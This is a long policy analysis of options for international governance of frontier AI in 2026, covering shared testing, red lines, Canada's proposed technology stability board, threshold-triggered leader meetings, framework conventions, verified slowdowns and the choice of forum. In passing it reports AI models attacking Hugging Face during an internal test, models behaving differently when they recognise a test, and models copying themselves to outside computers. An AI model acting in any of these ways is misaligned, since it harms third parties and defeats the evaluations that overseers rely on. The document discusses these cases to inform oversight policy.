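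Recognition can be conditional, though. Each member could keep the right to repeat a test, send an observer to a foreign one, or stop recognising an institute that does poor work. These safeguards do little to improve the science of testing. Mengesha cites research in which even sophisticated evaluations of a model's abilities failed to capture the risks of real use, so several countries could agree on a test that misses the danger. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, raised a different worry, that standards can be strong on paper and still achieve little if nobody has the means to enforce them.

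### Red lines

A government that agrees to red lines has to ban the listed AI uses and behaviours at home and decide whether the ban also covers its own armed forces and intelligence services. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 public appeal, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

How hard it is to get leaders to agree to a red line depends almost entirely on whether anyone wants to do what it forbids. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was valuable reassurance, but neither leader had to give up anything he was known to want. A red line against AI systems that attack foreign computer networks would be much harder to agree, because several governments already carry out such attacks and want to get better at them.

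Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned a whole class of weapons without any inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Supporters can reply that many of the likely offenders in AI are private companies, which a government can inspect on its own territory without foreign inspectors. This seems right for companies, but domestic inspections would not stop a government from hiding its own projects, as the Soviet government did.

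Some red lines also turn out to be capability thresholds. If leaders ban models that copy themselves to outside computers, someone has to decide whether the ban covers a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts under artificial conditions. Once negotiators write down a test and a number, they are drafting a capability threshold and face the same measurement problems.

### Canada's technology stability board

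A standing body would have staff, members and regular meetings, so governments would not have to start over at each summit. The most prominent proposal is from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who said in mid-September 2026 that a global "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense.

The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) gives the fullest description of the board's purpose. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that the board would evaluate AI models before their release. He had raised the idea with G7 counterparts that day and discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. Reporters asked him the next day whether Canada was leading the effort. According to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026),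 he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to $150 million for work on safer AI by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Carney called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk" and proposed a more modest start, in which governments would first find ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Canada's official account of his meeting with Xi the day before included a promise of closer cooperation on AI governance but no coordinating body or timetable. The board was still only a proposal on 3 December, when Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that Carney and Solomon were still promoting it. Solomon said that something had to be set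 up very quickly.

#### How the Financial Stability Board works

Carney knows the model well. He became chairman of the FSB in November 2011 and later served a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*. Governments created the FSB's predecessor after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s to coordinate the bodies that write financial standards. G20 leaders enlarged and renamed it in 2009, after the banking crash.

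The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, along with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and several standard-setting bodies. Both the United States and China belong. The board decides by consensus and has a small secretariat in Basel. Its chair reports to the G20, as Andrew Bailey (2026) did in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* before the ministers' October meeting in Bangkok.

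The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB monitors the financial system and makes recommendations, as RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* explains. If members agree that banks should hold more capital, each country still has to change its own rules.

Much of the pressure to do so comes from peer review. In a country review, officials from other members examine how far one country has acted on earlier advice, most of it from IMF and World Bank assessments. In a thematic review, they compare all the members on a single standard. The FSB publishes the results, so a finance ministry that has done nothing has to explain itself to its peers and investors.

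Countries outside the FSB have less say in its decisions. In *From Crisis Response to Global Financial Coordination* (2026), a United Nations University interview about the FSB's development, Daniel Bradlow explains that the FSB created regional consultative groups to connect its decisions with other parts of the world. He thinks the G20 should do the same because it also has a legitimacy problem.

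#### Where the comparison fails

National regulators, not the FSB, inspect banks and approve financial products before sale, using legal powers they had long before the FSB existed. Evaluating models before release, as Solomon described, would therefore be a much stronger function than any the FSB has. A board that copied the FSB would instead coordinate national bodies that test models, but several countries would first have to create such bodies or give them legal powers. In the United States, Trump's June order only invited companies to submit new models, so peer reviewers would have little American practice to examine.

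Reviewers also need something to measure. Bank regulators can compare how much capital two banks hold against losses, even if they argue about the details, but AI testers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Governments' incentives also differ. A failing bank usually hurts its home country first and then spreads the damage through loans and markets, so every finance ministry has reasons to want tough supervision at home and abroad. With frontier AI, the home country gets most of the profit and prestige, while an attack using the model may hit another country.

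The politics are also worse. In 2009 the US government wanted an international response to the financial crash, but in February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

The FSB's work on AI shows that this kind of body can warn governments quickly but has to leave the release of a model to them. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) reported that the FSB had not designed the practices to deal directly with the risks of frontier models, though some might help. By the end of August Bailey had written to finance ministers to warn them about those models, especially their effect on cyber risk. The FSB (2026) summarised his letter as a call for authorities to support safe and responsible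 release.

A weak board might still be worth having. The FSB's lack of legal force is probably one reason the United States and China can both be members, and a similar board for AI would not need a treaty. It could publish reviews of each country's testing system. It could also list the AI companies whose failure would do the widest harm, much as the FSB publishes an annual list of banks that must meet stricter capital rules. But if leaders create such a board, they should not tell the public that it will check models before release.

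#### The earlier Geotechnology Stability Board

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) summarises the plan. Experts on the board would look for weaknesses in the international system that rapid AI progress might expose, and coordinate the response when something went wrong. They would work closely with large technology companies, which the plan compares to banks too important to be left out of financial regulation.

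This board was mainly for crises, whereas Solomon described something closer to a gatekeeper. Eurasia Group also did not expect the board to restrain a race between the great powers. Alongside it, the group wanted a UN scientific panel on AI and a monitoring regime between the United States, China and their largest technology companies. Carney's years at the FSB are enough to explain why the Canadian idea so closely resembles Eurasia Group's in its name and financial model, so the resemblance isn't evidence that one came from the other.

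### Meetings that a capability threshold triggers

Leaders can agree in advance to meet if an AI model gets a certain test result. This is a smaller commitment than it sounds, because they don't have to promise any particular outcome from the meeting. Each leader does have to decide which abilities are alarming enough to require a meeting, whose test counts, and whether to accept a date that depends on when someone else's model gets that result.

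In May 2024 ministers from 27 countries, meeting in Seoul, agreed to work on identifying when AI would pose severe risks, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not produce shared thresholds. Companies have set their own, including Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Each company chooses its levels and mostly judges for itself whether a model has reached them. Mengesha notes that these policies have clear internal triggers but treat each hazard separately and barely address how organisations would respond together.

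To fill that gap, Mengesha proposes a registry of responses. A public authority would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for conflicts and gaps in the plans. To discourage empty promises, participants could put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha expects resistance, because a company or agency that writes down its triggers has less room to bargain later.

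#### A worked example

Suppose ten governments, including those of the United States and China, agree on a threshold for AI cyberattacks. Their leaders will meet if a model can break into a well-defended company network from start to finish, without human help, in at least half of its attempts on a shared test. The numbers and deadlines in this example are invented.

On day 0 a developer runs the test, because nobody else has the model yet, and the model succeeds in six out of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach five or more successes about 37% of the time, and leaders would then meet without good reason. A model with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time, and leaders would miss a case they wanted to catch. With 100 attempts, both errors drop below 3%. The agreement therefore has to fix the number of attempts. It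 also has to fix the tools and time the model gets, because a developer who wants to avoid the meeting can give it less of both.

Measurement could also fail because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or because the developer waits until just before release to measure it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a threshold that applies only to models about to be released would miss incidents of that kind.

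By day 1 the developer has told its home government's safety institute, and by day 8 the institute has repeated the test with an observer from another country. This step fails if the institute lacks the staff or the legal right to use the model, or if the home government refuses the observer. The home government may also prefer to classify the result and tell nobody, because a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks is useful to a spy agency.

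On day 9 the home government notifies the other nine through their contact points. The notice should give the result without the method, since details could help a rival imitate the model or a thief decide what to steal. But the notice is more likely to come too late than to reveal too much. Australians learned of the June intrusion into their government's portal only after 98 days.

Leaders meet by video on day 16, after their sherpas have had a week to prepare options. The meeting has to happen automatically, because arguing over whether to call it could take longer than that week. Even so, a leader may send a minister instead, or spend the hour disputing the test.

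The leaders could delay general release while hospitals and power companies fix the flaws the model can find. They could limit access to people who defend networks, order better protection for the model's weights, or require every developer close to the threshold to run the same test. They could also suspend the training of anything more capable, or do nothing. Most of the ten leaders have no frontier company in their country and could only restrict sales in their own markets. In practice, the developer's home government has to act. It may lack a law written for the purpose, but it may have other tools, such as the export controls Washington used in June.

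The most important sentence in such an agreement may be the one that sets the default for when leaders can't agree. If ten leaders decide by consensus, whoever prefers the default wins most of the contested cases. If the model stays on hold until they jointly lift the hold, a government that wants it released has to persuade the other nine. If the model is released unless they jointly stop it, that government only has to refuse to join them.

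The sequence would fit within the 30 days of early access in Trump's order only if the developer tests at the start of that period. That would leave two weeks for any decision to take effect.

A general objection is that a threshold written today will look arbitrary within a year. Leaders could ask a technical panel to revise the test every few months without renegotiating the duty to meet. That would keep the threshold current, but it probably wouldn't solve the problem of the first false alarm, after which several leaders will be less willing to come to the next meeting. Mengesha warns that false alarms make people trust a trigger less and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

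### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets goals, principles and a procedure for negotiating further agreements, called protocols, which contain the specific duties. States join each protocol separately. The ozone treaties followed this pattern, with the Montreal Protocol coming 30 months after the Vienna Convention.

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues proposed one for AI. They wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The convention would have three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about whether and how to build systems far more capable than people. Possible protocols covered subjects from access to AI to its military use, but they wanted one on public safety and security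 first. It might sort AI into four tiers:

| Level of risk | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Low | No international rules |
| Higher | National regulation and licensing, based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only inside a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | A ban until sufficient safety measures exist |

A council would make the political decisions, and a scientific commission would advise it. An agency would set standards and monitor whether states applied them. A laboratory would do joint research, and some form of tribunal would settle disputes.

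Joining the third tier is a lot to ask of a leader, because it means handing the country's most advanced work to an institution it doesn't control. The first aim is expensive, at least for rich countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues noted that just 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe, and argued that many would miss the gains from AI unless governments intervened. They thought states would be more likely to agree to redistribute those gains, and to keep their promise, if they made it before the money existed. That suggests a bargain in which poorer countries accept the safety rules in return for access and a share of the income.

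They also thought speed was necessary because there was a small chance that AI would pose global-scale risks within a few years. Two years later, the companies' disclosures about Hugging Face and other targets made part of that concern less hypothetical. International institutions developed differently from the proposal. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. The UN created a scientific panel, which resembles the proposed commission, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The September Call and the Paris Declaration, which leaders and companies signed on 9 November 2026, are political statements, not treaties. None of these includes the tiers or the joint laboratory.

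Critics of framework conventions usually complain that states join the easy part and then stop. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues answer that a core group could adopt the AI protocol first and improve it over time. A core group could start the lower tiers this way, but the upper two would not work without the United States and China. Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves say the protocol should eventually apply to every country, so that none builds systems that endanger the rest. The ozone negotiations were fast for a treaty, but they still took 30 months, and several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

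### A verified agreement to slow or stop

The most demanding request is that states limit AI development itself and let others check. Negotiators would have to choose something they can count, such as the advanced chips in a data centre or the total computing used to train one model. Each party would declare its large data centres, and inspectors or tamper-resistant instruments would check these declarations. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Eurasia Group suggested in 2023 that the United States and China apply Cold War-style guardrails to advanced semiconductors and data centres.

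Leaders would have to hold back their country's companies, open sensitive sites to a rival and decide beforehand what to do about cheating. The country would lose growth, face delays to useful applications such as medical research, and give up its lead, if it has one.

At the New Delhi session, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argued for slowing AI development. He wants the slowdown to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development is safe, which would commit governments to a limit with no end date. He pointed out that heads of leading AI companies had asked for a slowdown, which competition prevented any of them from carrying out alone. Companies have since made pacing proposals. Cormann, who is usually more cautious, also told the session that occasionally "we should actually pause" to test and monitor.

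Opponents of a limit expect the other side to cheat and the honest party to lose its lead. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept showing outsiders its companies' model weights, but counting chips would at least not require that. The Cold War precedent is also somewhat encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union began by verifying what they could see from outside. Their 1972 agreements relied on satellites to count missile launchers, and they did not accept inspectors on each other's territory until a 1987 treaty.

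The comparison has limits, since satellite photos can show a data centre but not what its computers are doing. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount required halved each year, after three years a company could stay within the limit and train a model that would originally have needed eight times the limit. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each time over who loses more. For this reason, a short pause at a defined point is easier to verify than a permanent limit, although it achieves less.

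### Requests that leaders will sign and requests that matter

For almost all of these measures, the version that leaders could sign at the next summit differs from the version that would change what companies do.

| Measure | Easy to sign | Likely to change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Voluntary summaries once a year | Notice within 24 hours, with penalties for delay |
| Common tests | A list of recommended tests | No sales in member countries without a pass |
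| Red lines | A joint statement | National criminal law, with inspections |
| Technology stability board | A forum that publishes reviews | A body that tests models before release |
| Threshold meetings | A promise to consult | A hold on release until leaders lift it |
| Framework convention | Principles and a secretariat | A protocol with licensing and bans |
| Slowdown | Support for pacing in principle | An inspected limit on training |

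Governments usually keep easier promises, partly because they would have done much of what they promised anyway. But a leader may announce success and move on, making the same request harder to repeat. Asking only for stronger promises has also failed before. In 1996, governments adopted a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, but it has never taken effect because all 44 listed countries must ratify it and several, including the United States, have not.

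A conditional agreement can still help with frontier AI, where each side fears moving first. The United States and China could sign a limit that binds neither until both have ratified it. Getting two named countries to ratify is much easier than getting 44, though either one could still block the agreement.

Some of the easier requests also help more than others with the harder ones. When two countries' institutes run the same test, they begin to produce measurements that both governments trust, which a capability threshold needs in order to work. Timely incident reports show which capabilities need a threshold, and contact points let governments tell each other that a model has crossed one. A general statement about trustworthy AI does none of this. If a campaign can get only a weak agreement, it should probably ask for reporting and joint testing before principles.

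Carney's suggestion in Shenzhen that governments start with monitoring and learning from incidents fits this approach better than it may appear, though it is far weaker than testing models before release. To build on it, Canada would need to persuade other leaders to set a date for deciding whether the board should have access to models and what a government must do if the board finds a model dangerous.

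## Choosing the forum and the leaders to bring together

A proposal such as Canada's needs a group of leaders who can adopt it, and the choice of group limits what it can achieve. The United States can block the text if it takes part, but without it the text will not bind most of the companies that build frontier models. A group of ten leaders may finish in weeks a text that 193 governments cannot finish in years, but the other 183 will ask why they should follow rules they had no part in writing.

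| Forum | Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | 29 participants at first, about 90 or more since 2025, plus companies | Now about once a year | Fairly broad, but the host picks the guests | No permanent staff |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU, without China | Yearly summit, with officials at work in between | Weak outside its members | Ministers continue the work |
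| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yearly summit, by consensus | Covers most of the world economy | Bodies such as the FSB report to it |
| United Nations | 193 states | Usually years | The strongest | Permanent staff, but few ways to compel anyone |
| US–China talks | The two leading AI powers | As fast as two leaders want | None for other states | Each side's own agencies |
| Self-selected groups | Any state that agrees | Weeks or months | Depends on who joins | Members' own laws and markets |

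### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government started the AI summit series in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. A smaller group of leaders, without China, met the next day and agreed on a statement about safety testing.

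Britain and South Korea ran the next summit together in May 2024, with the same governments. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to present their plans for managing severe risks at the following summit, in Paris. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a paper from an Oxford research group, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) see this as evidence that regular meetings turn discussion into commitments. One of the lead authors, Henry de Zoete, had run Britain's preparations for Bletchley, so they were not entirely detached. Still, having to present their plans to governments on a fixed date probably did give the companies a reason to finish them.

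France renamed the February 2025 meeting the "AI Action Summit", expected more than 90 countries, and added subjects such as the future of work and culture. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI there. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the international statement (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain, which had started the series of summits, also refused to sign.

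India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, emphasised adoption and development. Indian conglomerates announced data-centre investments worth tens of billions of dollars. Safety was one subject among many, covered in sessions like the one where Cormann and Tallinn discussed a pause. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The summits' subject changed partly because each host chose it, and Velasco and colleagues observed that these choices largely followed the host's national priorities. The guest list also grew, and most of the new countries have no frontier company to restrain. They want access, investment and skills, and they had little to do at a summit about catastrophic risks from other countries' models. American policy changed too when Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. The change of subject is a serious loss for a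 campaign that wants limits on frontier models, because no other regular meeting of leaders had those models as its main subject.

### The Oxford proposals for the series

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues feared that the series would drift. They proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. A core group would run Track 1, which would deal only with governing advanced AI. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest, with a much wider guest list and an agenda that the host controls. If leaders sign a declaration, it should come from Track 1.

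States would qualify for the core group based on criteria such as their AI capabilities, expert talent and jurisdiction over leading developers. The paper lists 16 likely members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The leading AI companies would join them, as observers if only states can be members. Two of the paper's 30 authors worked for Google DeepMind, but including companies has a practical basis, since only they could have made the Seoul commitments.

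The list has no African or Latin American government. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile were all at Bletchley, so the proposed core is narrower than the summit it is meant to restore. Velasco and colleagues accept that a small group will look exclusive and offer Track 2 as compensation, but governments included only in the discussion of benefits may find that inadequate.

The remaining choices concern how much structure to add:

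- **Hosts.** The G7 rotates its hosts in a fixed order, while countries bid to hold the UN climate conferences. Velasco and colleagues would rotate between regions and let core members in each region bid, with a decision two years ahead. They favour neutral venues, so that rival powers will attend.
- **Staff.** A small permanent team would keep records and continue from one summit to the next. A full secretariat would do this better, but it needs money and a home that everyone trusts. The OECD, for example, does not include China.
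- **Agenda.** Three successive hosts would plan together, following a roadmap that a committee of core members updates.
- **Frequency.** Leaders would meet once a year, with a technical and ministerial meeting in between.

These changes would make the series more predictable, but hosts would keep final authority over what their summit produces, so a host with little interest in safety could follow the roadmap in the meetings and leave it out of the results. Velasco and colleagues themselves think sustained political will matters more than any particular design, and the Paris summit supports their view. The United States attended but refused to sign, and neither a secretariat nor a better guest list would have changed that.

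### The time between summits

The gaps between the AI summits grew while AI development sped up. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, Paris less than nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi twelve months after Paris. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. At that rate, the company would release about 30 models between two annual summits.

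The count exaggerates the problem, since many releases are small improvements, and a good agreement would not need changing for each of them. A better measure is how long leaders wait to discuss something alarming. On average, an event on a random date comes six months before the next annual summit. The interim meetings in the Oxford plan would halve the wait for ministers and experts, but not for leaders. In 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos two months after the New Delhi summit, and OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July. Leaders who relied on the summit series would not discuss either one until 2027.

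Sherpas also settle most of a summit's text in the weeks before, so an incident just before the meeting may come too late to change it. A yearly summit suits slow work, such as agreeing on how to test models. For emergencies, leaders need an agreement that lets them meet at short notice, like the threshold meetings described above, or a smaller group that can act without waiting for a host. The leaders who issued the September Call had a signed declaration with companies seven weeks later.

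### The UN route

The UN's claim to lead rests on how many countries it brings in. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI, which means other forums had left out more than half the world's governments.

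Forums that include many countries take longer to set up. Governments agreed in September 2024 to hold the Global Dialogue, settled its terms in August 2025 and first met in July 2026. The process took 22 months, even though the Dialogue doesn't commit governments to anything.

At a special summit on AI safety that the UN and the Barbadian government held in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't carry out these tasks alone. He had already raised the idea at the General Assembly, but in Bridgetown he added a deadline, urging states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage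 AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Guterres set the deadline himself, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mainly an appeal for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

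The General Assembly could adopt a framework within a year, because it can pass a resolution by majority vote and no country has a veto there, unlike in the Security Council, which discussed AI on 23 September. But its resolutions do not bind states. If the Assembly adopted a framework over American objections, the framework would resemble an agreement among willing states, with far more members and a better claim to legitimacy. If the Assembly waited for consensus, it would probably drop independent oversight first, because the US government objects to that most.

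### The American position and the G20

In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the September Call, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, which he calls "super intelligence". "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also said his government would watch AI closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly.

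Kratsios argues that all new technologies pass through similar stages, so governments should fund basic research, help inventions reach the market and encourage people to adopt products they can trust. He wants them to apply each industry's existing rules and add new ones only for what is new. His example is drone deliveries, which needed new regulations because aviation rules were not written for them on a large scale. On this view, a global AI regulator would duplicate the work of bodies that already understand medicine or banking, and would slow growth everywhere. The US government also has more to lose from such a regulator than any other government, since most of the companies concerned are based in the US.

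This works fairly well for AI in a hospital or a bank, but less well for a general-purpose model that breaks into another company's network during an internal test, because no industry regulator is responsible for that model. Kratsios's exception for new problems might cover this case, but his government has not offered to handle it through an international body.

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026, so it could do more than object. At a sherpas' meeting in Washington at the end of June, American negotiators pressed to limit the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", and to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cites two anonymous delegates for this account, one of whom complained that the Americans treated the gathering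 as a backdrop for a photograph of Trump and Xi. Both delegates had an interest in complaining, and neither the White House nor the State Department immediately responded.

On 1 September, before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to establish new bodies for overseeing AI. Stan calls this position procedural because the United States opposed institutions that could write rules but did not propose rules of its own. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the meeting in person, and Elon Musk joined by video.

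All the members endorsed the ministers' statement when the meeting ended the next day, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The statement includes the "Carolina principles for emerging technology", which closely follow Kratsios's argument, including his preference for existing rules in each industry. The United States therefore got its principles into a text that Canada and the European Union also accepted. IANS reported no pledge against new bodies, so the United States apparently did not get the ban on them that the official had described.

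People who disagree with the American position can therefore argue that frontier AI raises the kind of novel question for which the principles allow new regulation. They can also give the work to an existing body. The FSB, for example, warned finance ministers about frontier models in August, and Canada might find it easier to attach its board to an existing organisation than to found a new one. The American government might object to this too, but it would need a different argument.

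G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14–15 December, so in early December they had not yet issued their text on AI. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a guide to the meeting, lists AI under innovation, with the aim of "supporting super intelligence". The G20 cannot compel its members. But Stan points out that national governments cite its language when they act at home, so even a sentence against international oversight could help companies opposing a domestic law.

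### The Chinese position

Xi Jinping's public position is nearly the opposite. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China says the UN should have the main role in governing AI. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters.

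Access to technology is a large part of China's appeal to other governments. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that this success had frightened the United States into asking for talks. They expected the United States to impose more controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced, and thought the controls would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

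The Chinese government has so far supported global governance without conceding much. It can join a UN dialogue without letting anyone inspect its laboratories, and promise human control without specifying who checks. China might not accept verification of its most capable models, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that it would if outsiders needed access to the weights. But because of American refusals, Xi has not had to decide whether to accept it. If the US government proposed a verified limit, China's response would reveal more about its position than its speeches do.

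Some Chinese scholars make a narrower case. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, who works on security policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. Xiao thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

### What the United States and China have agreed

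Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start that dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The American team consisted of technical experts under a White House adviser, while the Chinese one included political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the Chinese side hoped the talks would stabilise the whole relationship, much as climate talks once had, while the American side was concerned with national security and managing the technology's risks. The two sides did not hold another round under Biden.

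Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side while also negotiating on trade. A Treasury secretary can offer concessions that an AI official can't, but a quarrel over tariffs or chip exports may now stop the safety talks as well. Before Xi's state visit in September, economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

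At the end of the visit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements. They are almost identical, but the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI", and it promised the next exchange by November, while the State Council promised it in November.

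The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and much of what is known about that conversation comes from the US side. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

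| Understanding | Who put it in writing |
|---|---|
| Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both governments |
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (September 2026) | Both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments |
| AI "always under human control" (November 2026) | China |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Neither; Trump said it |
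| Humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | Neither; Bessent said it |

The understanding about military decisions would be by far the broadest of these if it held, because it covers all weapons, not only nuclear ones. But nobody outside the meeting can tell what it means. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone chose a general description of the targets a week earlier. A spoken promise may still calm a rival for a while, and leaders sometimes say things in private that they would refuse to sign. But neither side's officials can carry out the promise without knowing what their leader accepted, and either leader can later deny it.

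The incident channel is more solid, but the announcements leave open who will answer it, what counts as an incident and how soon a government has to report one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders who endorse talks without capable agencies behind them get "a channel rather than a process". The agencies would have to evaluate models, define thresholds and have the authority to follow through. This seems right, and people outside government can help by drafting the missing definitions and showing them to officials on both sides.

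Three days after rejecting a "globalist scheme" in New York, Trump agreed to the dialogue and the channel with Xi. The two decisions are consistent if he objects to bodies in which other countries can outvote or inspect the United States. In that case, direct talks are the most promising way to involve him, and a proposal for the two governments to exchange incident reports has a better chance if it is made there than if it comes from the UN. But other countries, which also suffer from the incidents, would have no say in what the two governments decide.

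### Going ahead without the United States and China

Many middle powers cannot wait for that bargain or do not trust it. Their main source of influence is their markets. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron said that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Declaration. Mottley wanted governments to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale," according to allAfrica.

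The European Union already applies its AI rules to companies that sell there, wherever they train their models, and its market of about 450 million people is too valuable for most developers to leave. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could stop selling there instead of meeting its conditions. Small states would therefore gain most from a joint rule under which a company that refuses one member's conditions loses access to every member's market.

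Market rules do not cover the damage a model can do before anyone sells it, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A group of buyers could partly close this gap by requiring companies, as a condition of selling anything, to report incidents inside their laboratories or to let outsiders test models before internal use. That would be a large demand, but it would not need Washington's consent.

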